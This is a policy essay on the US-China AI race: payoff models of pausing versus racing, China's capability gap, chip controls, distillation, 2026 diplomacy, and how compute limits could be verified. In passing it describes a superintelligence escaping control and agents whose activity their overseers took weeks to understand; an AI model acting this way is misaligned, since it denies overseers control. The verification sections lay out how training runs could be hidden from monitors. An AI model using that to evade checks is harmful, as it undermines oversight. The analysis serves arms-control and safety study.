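Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) make the case for Casar's reply at length in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They argue that a superintelligence that escaped control would itself become the dominant power, even over the country that built it. Racing makes this more likely, they say, because careful development takes longer and rivals have less time for safety research and less reason to share what they learn.

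Racing could be dangerous even before anyone builds a superintelligence. Governments that expected a rival to gain a decisive advantage have sometimes started wars to prevent it. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China claims, so AI would also be at stake in a crisis there. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either government would attack a nuclear-armed rival over software that looked harmless. They think the risk would grow if one side's AI were plainly improving itself.

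Some people take the risk of losing control of AI seriously and still want to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a "healthy lead" would let the United States use part of it to work on safety at the critical moment, and then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan depends on China neither attacking first nor refusing the terms. It also depends on Washington using the lead for safety, which looks doubtful under a president who said that people warning about AI were "bringing up things that won't happen".

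Even if Casar is right that nobody can win, it doesn't follow that one country should stop while the other carries on. That depends on how much danger the first country removes by stopping.

### A game for two governments

Suppose two countries each choose whether to pause or race. If both pause, each gets 5 points. If one races alone, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so each gets 5 on average. A catastrophe leaves both countries with −100, whatever they would otherwise have gained. The numbers are only illustrative. Suppose also that any racing, by one country or two, brings a catastrophe with probability *p*. Each country can then expect:

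| Its own choice | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 5 | −100*p* |
| **Race** | 10 − 110*p* | 5 − 105*p* |

The lone racer's payoff, for example, is 10 × (1 − *p*) − 100 × *p*, which simplifies to 10 − 110*p*.

If the rival races, racing is the better choice at any risk short of certainty, because 5 − 105*p* is greater than −100*p* whenever *p* is less than 1. A country that pauses still faces the danger and only gives up its chance of winning. This is Johnson's argument, and it is correct on these assumptions.

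If the rival pauses, racing is better only when 10 − 110*p* is greater than 5, which means *p* must be below 1/22, or about 4.5 percent. Below that level, each country gains by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Above 4.5 percent, neither country gains by racing if the other has stopped, so a joint pause is stable as long as each trusts the other to keep it.

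Trump seems to think the risk from racing is close to zero, so he should want to race. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. If the risk from racing is anywhere near that, the United States should want a joint pause even if it could win by cheating on it. So the two men could agree about what China is likely to do and still disagree about whether to stop.

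The game also shows how much trust a joint pause needs. If *p* is the risk of catastrophe, a country should pause when it thinks the chance of its rival pausing too is higher than (1 − *p*) ÷ 21*p*. That threshold is about 90 percent when the risk is 5 percent, 43 percent when the risk is 10 percent, and 19 percent when the risk is 20 percent. Better evidence of danger can therefore make up for a lack of trust, which is why incidents such as OpenAI's matter for diplomacy.

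The calculation so far assumes that one racer is as dangerous as two. It is more realistic to assume that a second racer adds to the risk, because there are more dangerous systems and less time for caution. Suppose the risk is 10 percent with one racer and 20 percent with two. If its rival races, a country has an expected payoff of −10 if it pauses and 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 100, or −16, if it races too. Pausing is now better even if the other country never stops. This holds as long as the second racer raises the risk from 10 percent to more than about 14 percent.

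Casar's ban would apply whatever China did, so he needs an assumption like this one. The case for a joint halt requires only a risk above 4.5 percent and enough trust. Casar could defend the unconditional ban by arguing that American companies cause much of the danger. That is plausible, since they build the most capable models and all the break-ins disclosed over the summer involved their models.

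### What the game leaves out

The result depends heavily on how bad it is to lose. The game scores losing the race as 0, a disappointing but bearable outcome. Someone who expects permanent domination by the Chinese Communist Party would score it much lower. At −12 or below, racing is again the better response to a racing rival, even with risks of 10 and 20 percent. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, compare this attitude to the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind.

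Each country also chooses only once in the game. A real government could pause, watch its rival for a few months and start again if the rival cheated. It would then lose some time, but not necessarily the race. This works only if it notices the cheating quickly, which depends on verification.

The political scientist Robert Jervis explained in 1978 why two governments that both prefer peace may still arm. In this "security dilemma", the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe, so they respond, and everyone ends up in more danger. Jervis thought the dilemma was worst when attacking was easier than defending and when states could not tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI may meet both conditions, because moving first could bring a large advantage and a data centre looks the same from outside whether it is designing medicines or training a model to hack. Governments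 can count planes and missiles, but two governments could look at the same AI models and each conclude that it was ahead, or that it was about to lose.

The game offers only racing or pausing, but a country can also race more or less carefully. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied that choice in a 2016 paper, "Racing to the precipice". *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates their model. Each team has some level of capability and chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The winner avoids disaster with a probability equal to its level of safety. How much safety the teams give up depends on their "enmity", or how much each would hate to see another team win.

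When every team knows how capable the others are, the winner's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3. If it thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster, the enmity is 1 and it will accept a 70 percent chance of disaster to win. If the enmity is 0.5, it will accept 40 percent. Aschenbrenner could cite this result because a longer lead makes the winner safer. Casar could also cite it because politicians who describe a Chinese victory as a catastrophe raise the enmity.

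Keeping a rival well behind has its own danger. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Players who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and players also responded to their opponents' last move. The players were volunteers, not governments, but the result is a reason to doubt that China would develop AI carefully if it were losing badly.

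### How far behind is China?

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and later that month posted its weights for anyone to download. Moonshot says the model is comparable to the best American models, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), senior fellow Chris McGuire called it probably the most capable Chinese model and the best open-weight model from any country.

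Estimates of the remaining gap vary widely:

- **Overall performance.** Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).
- **Time.** Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, estimated that Chinese open-weight models were four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Some analysts thought Kimi K3 could cut the gap to "weeks", as Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reported.
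- **Hacking.** American and British government testers found a much larger gap. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, compared with an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

The hacking result is the most relevant to national security, and it comes from official testers with no product to sell. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) included a test of whether a model can build a complete attack from a known software flaw. Percentages on general tests are less informative because, when the best models are close to full marks, even a much better model can gain only a few points.

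A four-month gap is also substantial, because at the pace METR measured, a model four months behind would manage tasks a little less than half as long as the leading model's.

These comparisons cover only public models, so they miss anything a company keeps to itself. They also date from around the middle of the year, before OpenAI released Astra. But no estimate puts China years behind. If American companies stopped completely and Chinese companies kept their pace, the American lead in public models might last about as long as the current lag, which is a matter of months. The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill would almost certainly last longer than that.

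However, a pause could delay a lab by less than its own length if companies kept installing chips in the meantime. In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months whether or not a lab is using it for research. By the model's equations, a lab that paused for six months at the start of the race would finish only about two and a half months later than it would have without the pause, because it would resume with twice the computing power. But investors may not want to buy chips for companies that are forbidden to use them.

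### What chip controls have achieved

China's shortage of advanced chips is the best reason to think it would not get far ahead during an American pause. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. According to Bloomberg Intelligence, American labs use plentiful Nvidia chips to push performance as far as possible, while Chinese companies use fewer resources and may sacrifice some performance.

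Chinese companies can get around the controls by renting chips in data centres outside China and using them over the internet. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted exports to data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing power to companies from countries under American arms embargoes, including China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes the rule as a limit on remote access. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule also requires export licences for five more countries.

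Washington has been inconsistent about the controls. Before issuing the new rule, it had loosened them several times and allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. The administration was still divided over foreign chip sales when it issued the rule, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had challenged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in the White House Situation Room earlier that month. American investigators had also been looking since 2024 at foreign companies they suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

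It is hard to tell how well the controls have worked. Chinese companies narrowed the gap while the controls were in force, but they might have caught up already if they could have bought every chip they wanted. The new rule is also too recent to have had much effect on today's models.

Chip controls and a pause would work better together than separately. A country that pauses AI development has more to lose if its rival can get chips, and a rival with few chips cannot take full advantage of the pause. Sanders and Casar included export controls in their bill, so in this respect the bill is a better answer to Johnson than the slogan "end the AI arms race." But the controls also create a security dilemma. American officials may see them as a precaution, but Beijing can easily see them as an attempt to win, which makes China less likely to stop voluntarily.

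### Learning from American models

Chinese developers also make up for scarce chips by using American models to train their own. In distillation, developers train a smaller model on a powerful model's answers to questions or demonstrations of tasks. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that the practice has spread from universities into ordinary industrial use. It draws on more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents.

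A team may need little material to improve its model with another model's answers. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They translated the answers with another OpenAI model, assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to improve Alibaba's Qwen model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use from one expensive query. The Chinese team can indefinitely reuse a good answer produced with computing power that the American company paid for.

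Researchers have since distilled plans as well as answers. In a February 2026 paper, a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan used an OpenAI model to write plans for groups of AI agents working on programming problems, then used those plans to help train a smaller model to organise such work itself. Chinese military researchers have also trained systems on output from OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents (*Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026).

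Distillation is common worldwide and is not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors. American officials raised it with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026 and warned that some of it could be intellectual property theft. The regulators called it a standard technique and said they were open to acting against actual theft, but made no specific commitment.

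An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both accounts come from people with an interest in the answer, and nobody has published a measurement that would settle it. The second account is more likely to be right. Distillation still requires a lot of computing power and cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, so a Chinese company could not have built Kimi K3 from copied answers alone.

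If Washington is right about distillation, though, Johnson's objection is weaker. Chinese companies could keep learning from existing American models, but they would have no better ones to copy, so their progress would slow. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers waiting for breakthroughs by others. An American pause would then let China catch up fairly quickly but not get far ahead. But if Chinese engineers are making most of the progress themselves, China could overtake the United States and continue to advance.

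Distillation also makes winning less valuable. In the game, a country that races alone gets 10 points and its rival gets nothing. If the rival can copy much of the leader's work within months, the split might be closer to 7 and 3. Racing against a paused rival then makes sense only if the risk of catastrophe is below about 2 percent, less than half the earlier threshold.

### Does China want superintelligence?

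Rendall and colleagues find little public evidence that China's government is trying to reach superintelligence first, though Trump and Johnson both assume that it is. They see less secrecy and fewer controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Technology companies, which benefit if Congress believes the story, did much of the lobbying behind it.

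The Chinese government says it wants AI in ordinary use, and its policies promote AI in factories, public services and scientific research. Government documents that Reuters reviewed encourage distillation, partly because small, cheap models are easier to use in manufacturing. The government would have less interest in small models if it cared only about reaching superintelligence first.

Some Chinese companies have larger ambitions. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and the ultimate goal was superintelligence. DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, has long described AGI as its aim. The evidence therefore supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion better for the Chinese government than for the companies. The government has enough power over these companies to stop them, but it could also decide to back them.

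Public statements are weak evidence about a secret programme, and a government that was behind would have good reason to hide one. American behaviour could also change China's plans. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to build AGI first. Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China is not racing now, it may feel forced to start if Americans keep insisting that it is. Jacob Coxon was more hopeful, telling reporters that Chinese developers were looking at the same problems and might reach the same conclusion, which would make "mutual slowing" easier.

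Some parts of Casar's plan would give up more to China than others. If Beijing mainly wants useful AI in its factories, an American ban on superintelligence alone would give up little that China is openly trying to win. A long pause on all advanced models would give up more, because Chinese companies are competing hard for the customers those models serve. The bill's list of warning signs would give up the most because, read literally, it would force American companies to withdraw their best models while people outside the United States could still download Kimi K3.

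## Could the United States and China agree on limits and check them?

By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI, to warn each other of serious incidents and to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. They had not agreed to limit the development of more capable models. Any such limit would need verification. Today an outside observer could probably spot a very large secret training run, but a smaller one could escape notice, and better algorithms keep increasing the capability of the models that smaller runs can produce.

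### The diplomacy of 2026

Unofficial talks came first. Sanders brought American and Chinese researchers together in April. In July more than 200 people, including Nobel laureates and AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, met at the papal villas near Rome. Their Rome Declaration, *Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026), called on governments and companies to "enable coordinated slowdown of frontier AI development" through shared mechanisms such as verification. It also opposed starting fully automated recursive self-improvement without the means to monitor and halt it. It did not propose a specific limit or explain how to check one. Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network thought its practical value would depend on governments turning its principles into rules, Clarke reported.

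Governments took up the subject in September, when their leaders met at the United Nations in New York. Leaders and ministers from 20 countries, including Canada, Germany, Singapore and South Africa, put their names to the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), as did the president of the European Commission. They called for mandatory testing before release and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and bring governments together when models reach certain capabilities.

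*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the count at 21 countries by the next day. Neither the United States nor China was on the original list. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, who helped write the text, said he kept hearing Trump say that only beating China mattered (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026, *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*). The heads of major AI companies also asked the UN for regulation that week, according to *Tech leaders to UN* (AsiaOne, 2026).

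The Trump-Xi summit in Washington, which Sanders had hoped would produce a treaty, ended on 25 September with two modest agreements on AI. The governments would hold a regular dialogue about its risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed the channel to Chinese officials five days earlier, in talks that left out chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

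The White House named the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called them the "AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for all AI, so the American name does not mean the two sides are discussing a ban on superintelligence. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to justify using the channel.

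Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline. That comparison gives some reason for hope, because Washington and Moscow agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963, less than seven weeks before they signed the test ban. But their scientists had already met in Geneva in 1958 to work out how to detect secret nuclear tests. The American and Chinese governments have announced no comparable study for AI.

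Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said this covered "any military decisions", then only "major" operations. The new understanding is broader than the one Xi reached with President Biden in 2024, which was that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it concerns how armed forces use AI and does not require either country to stop building more capable models.

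Before the meeting, Bessent had also expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would help prepare for checking limits, because inspectors from both countries would need to agree on what makes a model dangerous. A fourth meeting between the two presidents is due in Miami in mid-December.

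### What China says it wants

In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China's government supported keeping AI under human control, testing systems according to their risk, and having an international institution within the UN framework. In July 2025 it issued an action plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Xi repeated the point about human control in Washington in September. In Shenzhen he urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

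Beijing therefore sounds readier for an agreement than Washington does. But China is behind and would gain if the United States slowed down, so its talk of coordination is weak evidence that it would accept limits itself. Neither the 2023 initiative nor the 2025 plan proposes a cap on computing power, a pause or a ban on superintelligence. The initiative also states that every country has an equal right to develop AI and opposes technological monopolies and unilateral coercion, by which Beijing means measures such as the American chip controls.

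China would probably ask for relief from those controls in return for accepting inspections. Washington could offer to sell more chips to Chinese data centres that admit inspectors. The sales would give Beijing a reason to cooperate, and inspectors would know where those chips were, but China would have more computing power if the agreement collapsed.

### What would a limit cover?

Negotiators could limit what a model can do, how much AI contributes to AI research, or how much compute goes into training.

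A limit on capabilities would target the danger most directly, but inspectors could only test a finished model, and a cheating government could show them a weaker one. Automated research is even harder to check because it consists largely of AI agents writing code and running experiments, often in the same data centres that serve paying customers. OpenAI took weeks to understand what its own agents were doing on its systems, and a foreign inspector would have much less information.

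Training compute is only a rough guide to danger, but it needs chips, buildings and electricity, which leave physical traces. Most detailed proposals therefore rely on controlling chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), written for the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, compares eight proposals. Four set a maximum for a training run, ranging from 10^24 operations to 10^27, a thousand times higher. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposed 10^27 in 2025. The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill begins at 10^25.

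### Finding and counting the chips

New chips are the easiest to count because few companies can make them. ASML, a Dutch company, builds all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of those chips. Only three companies produce the fast memory the chips need. Inspectors at a few factories could record each new chip and track it to a known data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible for now because it would be too large and complex.

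American export controls may make this count harder. Bessent said in November that China had bought few of the Nvidia chips it was still allowed to import because it was trying to build its own. If China makes more of its chips at home, inspectors will learn less in Taiwan and need more access to Chinese factories.

Chips already in use are a bigger problem. Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without identifying the owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, but would still leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip is also not enough to find the building it is in. Epoch, which looked only for the largest sites, located just 15 percent of the chips.

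Satellites can find large sites by their cooling equipment. A data centre with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a leading model from 2022, draws about 10 megawatts and needs large water-cooled equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. A data centre with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits inside a shipping container. Software for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones.

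Electricity records are of limited help in finding hidden data centres. A data centre uses nearly the same amount of power day and night, but so do paper mills, smelters and Bitcoin mines. Inspectors would also need the local power company's cooperation, which a government hiding a site could forbid.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to tell forbidden training from permitted work such as answering customers' questions. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested a way to do this with a power meter outside the operator's control. In a large training run, thousands of chips repeatedly calculate together and then exchange results, with each cycle taking about a second. Power use rises and falls with each cycle, and a meter that takes at least two readings a second can detect the pattern.

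The method detected at least 96 percent of training runs when the operator was not trying to hide them, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Only one of the eight disguises the researchers tried beat it, and a full day of observation still caught at least 87 percent of the runs disguised that way. In small experiments, an operator using that disguise needed roughly two to four times as much compute to train an equally good model.

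The results are encouraging, but they come from simulated power data, and other machinery whose power use has a similar rhythm would set off false alarms. The meter also distinguishes training from ordinary use of a model, and much automated AI research would look like ordinary use. It could therefore help enforce a limit on training while recursive self-improvement continued undetected.

Future chips might also help verify an agreement by keeping a secure log of their work, or by shutting down unless an inspector regularly renewed their licence. Both governments would have to trust the hardware, though, and the operator could try to tamper with it. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in a chip it sold in China, which Nvidia denied. Beijing would be even more suspicious of an American chip designed to let foreigners switch it off.

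Inspectors could also check a declared training run by repeating part of it. The developer saves copies of the model during training, and inspectors rerun a short stretch to see whether they get the same result. This can expose a false declaration, but not an undeclared run. It also requires access to data and model weights that companies guard closely.

Inspectors can count chips, install cameras and confirm that machines are off. The last check is the simplest, so a complete halt would be easier to verify than a limit that allowed some kinds of work. But switching off the chips would also end the services people already use. Inspectors could also demand to visit a suspicious building at short notice, if someone had told them where to look.

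Whistleblowers might supply that information, since a large project needs many engineers, builders and suppliers, but a small one has fewer people who could talk. Relying on whistleblowers would also favour China, because a Chinese engineer who exposed a secret state project would risk prison, while Jacob Coxon could criticise Anthropic and OpenAI to an audience of millions.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that checking many kinds of agreement is probably feasible even at short notice, given enough political will and some access. But the same report finds that the "vast majority" of methods need years of research first. The two findings are compatible because the crudest methods need the least new technology:

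| Method | Available now? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Yes, for large sites | A way to recognise small sites |
| Chip records | Partly | A register that follows every chip, including Chinese ones |
| Inspectors | Yes | Permission to enter |
| Whistleblowers | Yes, mainly in the United States | Protection for people in China |
| Power meters | Tested in simulations | Trials at working data centres |
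| Rerunning training | Partly | A way to protect trade secrets |
| Reports from chips | Mostly not | Hardware that both sides trust |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends several layers of verification, so that a government that evades one can still be caught by another. For example, a government might disguise its power use, but it would also have to silence its staff and account for the missing chips.

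### How easily could a country hide a training run?

Suppose the limit is 10^25 operations, the figure in the Sanders-Casar bill. One of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which became widely available in 2025, can perform about 10^15 useful operations a second during training. A training run at that limit would therefore take one chip about 10^10 seconds, or 116,000 days. About 1,160 chips could finish it in 100 days.

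Each chip uses about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, so the site would draw about 2.3 megawatts. The satellite software missed a site larger than that. Epoch could not identify the owners of 1.1 million chips in China, and the run would need only about 0.1 percent as many. Many of those chips are slower than Blackwell chips, but even if they were five times slower, the run would need only about 0.5 percent of them.

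The same calculation gives very different results for other limits:

| Limit (operations) | Chips needed to finish in 100 days | Power | Time on a 10-megawatt site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 116 | 0.2 megawatts | 2 days |
| 10^25 | 1,160 | 2.3 megawatts | 23 days |
| 10^26 | 11,600 | 23 megawatts | 8 months |
| 10^27 | 116,000 | 230 megawatts | 6 years |

A training run of 10^27 operations would be hard to hide. It would need either a site that satellites should find or so much time that the model would be out of date when it was ready. A government could divide the work among 23 sites of 10 megawatts each, though sending data between them would slow the training. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that a country making a serious effort might conceal a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips. With 100,000 chips, a run of that size would take nine to ten months.

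Stricter limits are harder to check. Enforcing Aguirre's limit mostly means watching for very large data centres, while enforcing the bill's threshold in China would mean accounting for nearly every batch of a thousand chips, including those China bought before the agreement.

### Better algorithms weaken the limit

In 2024 Epoch AI researchers estimated that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. If that continues, a model that needs 10^27 operations today will need about an eighth as many in two years. A 10-megawatt site could then train it in nine to ten months instead of six years. After about four and a half years, the model would need 10^25 operations, and the same site could train it in 23 days.

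If AI speeds up research so that the requirement halves every four months, this will take a little over two years. Faster chips would shorten the time further, because the same compute would fit into a smaller building.

Negotiators could lower the limit every year as algorithms improve, but each reduction would make it harder to enforce. They could also restrict research into better algorithms. That would be extremely difficult to police, since a new method can start as a few lines of code and a small experiment. Halting the largest training runs might also slow this research, because the benefits of some ideas become clear only at large scale, but nobody knows how much it would slow.

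A compute limit could therefore hold for a few years but probably not permanently. This is a serious problem for the bill's permanent ban on superintelligence and a smaller one for a pause. Amodei thought even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. The two governments could use the time to develop better verification, but if the agreement started to fail just as AI became more dangerous, each would have a reason to cheat before the other did.

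### Testing the nuclear comparison

Casar cites nuclear arms control as proof that rivals can cooperate. The 1963 test ban supports him, but it also shows how the need for verification can narrow an agreement. The treaty provided for no inspections and did not need them, because each side could detect tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water without entering the other's territory. For example, American aircraft collected radioactive dust that had drifted out of the Soviet Union.

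Underground tests stayed legal because the two sides could not agree on inspections. The United States wanted to inspect suspicious tremors on Soviet soil and had reduced its demand to seven visits a year by early 1963. The Soviet Union offered no more than three because it feared that inspectors would spy.

The equivalent for AI would be a limit on only the largest training runs, which each country could watch for with its own satellites. This limit would be quicker to negotiate than a full ban and would not need inspectors. But the two nuclear powers responded to their treaty by testing underground, and AI developers would probably respond by getting more out of smaller runs.

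A later treaty is closer to a compute limit because it also set a number. In 1974 the two governments agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. American officials then argued for years about whether they could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough from a distance. The treaty took effect only in 1990, after the two sides had agreed to allow measurements at the test sites. AI development would continue during a similar 16-year delay over how to count computing operations.

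The nuclear comparison works best for chips. Like enriched uranium and plutonium, they are difficult to make, nobody can copy them, and a few factories control the supply. Chips are harder to track than nuclear material because they give off no radiation and companies use millions of them for harmless work. But a bomb needs only kilograms of material, while a frontier training run needs thousands of chips and megawatts of electricity, so in that respect a secret AI project is easier to find than a bomb in storage.

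Verification methods designed for nuclear weapons work badly for software. Every new bomb needs more nuclear material, but a developer can copy a finished model for almost nothing and store it on a few hard drives. A country that breaks the limit once can destroy the evidence and keep the model. Inspectors can confirm that a government has destroyed a missile, but not that it has deleted every copy of a model. They would therefore have to catch cheating during training, possibly within weeks.

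Commercial ownership of AI makes an agreement harder in some ways and easier in others. In 1963 the governments owned the nuclear weapons and the test sites, so they could stop testing without putting a company out of business. Today the United States and China would have to restrain companies with investors and paying customers, and each would suspect the other's inspectors of stealing trade secrets. But companies leave sales records, building permits and annual accounts that a secret weapons laboratory does not.

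Nuclear inspectors have already dealt with commercial secrets. Urenco, a European company, uses machines whose design is valuable and dangerous to enrich uranium for power stations. Since the 1980s, international inspectors have been able to enter its enrichment halls at short notice, under rules that protect the design. Similar rules could apply to data centres, but the governments that agreed to them for Urenco already had an interest in selling its fuel and in proving that its work was peaceful. The United States and China would first have to decide that they gain more from proving restraint than from keeping each other uncertain.

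## Did Washington move towards what Casar asked for?

Between the assembly and early December 2026, Washington moved towards regulating AI but barely towards a ban. Congress passed neither the bill nor a milder substitute. President Trump became more willing to admit that AI has dangers, but he still opposed robust regulation. The larger changes came from outside the government. Voters gave Democrats control of the next Congress, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic proposed limits on their own industry.

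### New allies but no hearing

A few days before the assembly, Casar asked Congress to hold hearings and pass "my and Bernie's superintelligence ban", Common Dreams reported. No committee appears to have held a hearing or vote on the bill since he introduced it. This is partly because the House's election break was due to start six days before the bill's introduction, which left a few weeks at the end of the year to consider it. The committee chairs were also Republicans with little reason to take it up.

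The day after the assembly, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, joined Casar in backing a pause on advanced AI, Stan reported. Her support matters beyond her own vote because she is the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls, and is in line to chair it in January. But a pause is the temporary part of the bill, and her statement did not bring a permanent ban any closer.

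Ro Khanna, a Democrat whose California district covers much of Silicon Valley, announced a rival plan at the end of September. His Human Control Over AI Act would outlaw self-improving AI until the federal government had safeguards in place, and violators could face criminal penalties, according to Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. The ban would be part of a broader bill to regulate the industry, and Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) describes it as temporary. Khanna takes the danger as seriously as Casar does, but his ban would cover only one way of building superintelligence.

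By November, Casar was heading in the same direction with his "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which he called a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason. Banning AI that improves itself would delay superintelligence if that is the quickest route to it. But the narrower ban is a real concession, because a company could still get there more slowly, with human researchers and ever larger training runs. In return, the bill would leave most of today's products alone and give Republicans less to object to.

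Congress also does not appear to have passed the Ratepayer Protection Act, which deals with the energy costs of data centres, a complaint much closer to voters' daily lives. The act would not have limited what AI companies could build, so passing it would not have advanced Casar's goal.

Members of Congress kept asking for action after the elections. When the head of Meta warned in November that superintelligence was arriving, one congresswoman asked how many more engineers and scientists would have to warn Congress before it regulated the industry, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026).

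### From "hoax" to "guardrails"

Trump's public position changed several times in ten weeks:

- **14 September.** The day before the assembly, he called fears that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported.
- **4 October.** He announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner.
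- **Early November.** He said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026).
- **19 November.** He told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

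His tone changed more than his policy. He had already accepted a need for guardrails in mid-September, on the same weekend that he rejected a slowdown, so his later remark about them is less of a reversal of "hoax" than it sounds. Both times, his condition was that the United States must stay ahead of China. That condition allows tests and incident reports, which take little time, but rules out an American pause unless China pauses too.

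The task force shows that the White House now treats AI as a security problem, and an intelligence chief is well placed to learn what foreign laboratories are doing. But a task force cannot order a company to stop training a model. The White House also issued an Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the Accord advocated industry-wide steps similar to his own September plan for outside evaluators. This was a move towards oversight, though advocating these steps is much weaker than requiring them.

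In June, Amodei had urged Trump to make safety tests compulsory. Trump had already signed an executive order on AI, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted the order to require tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Nothing public suggests that Trump had added such a requirement by early December.

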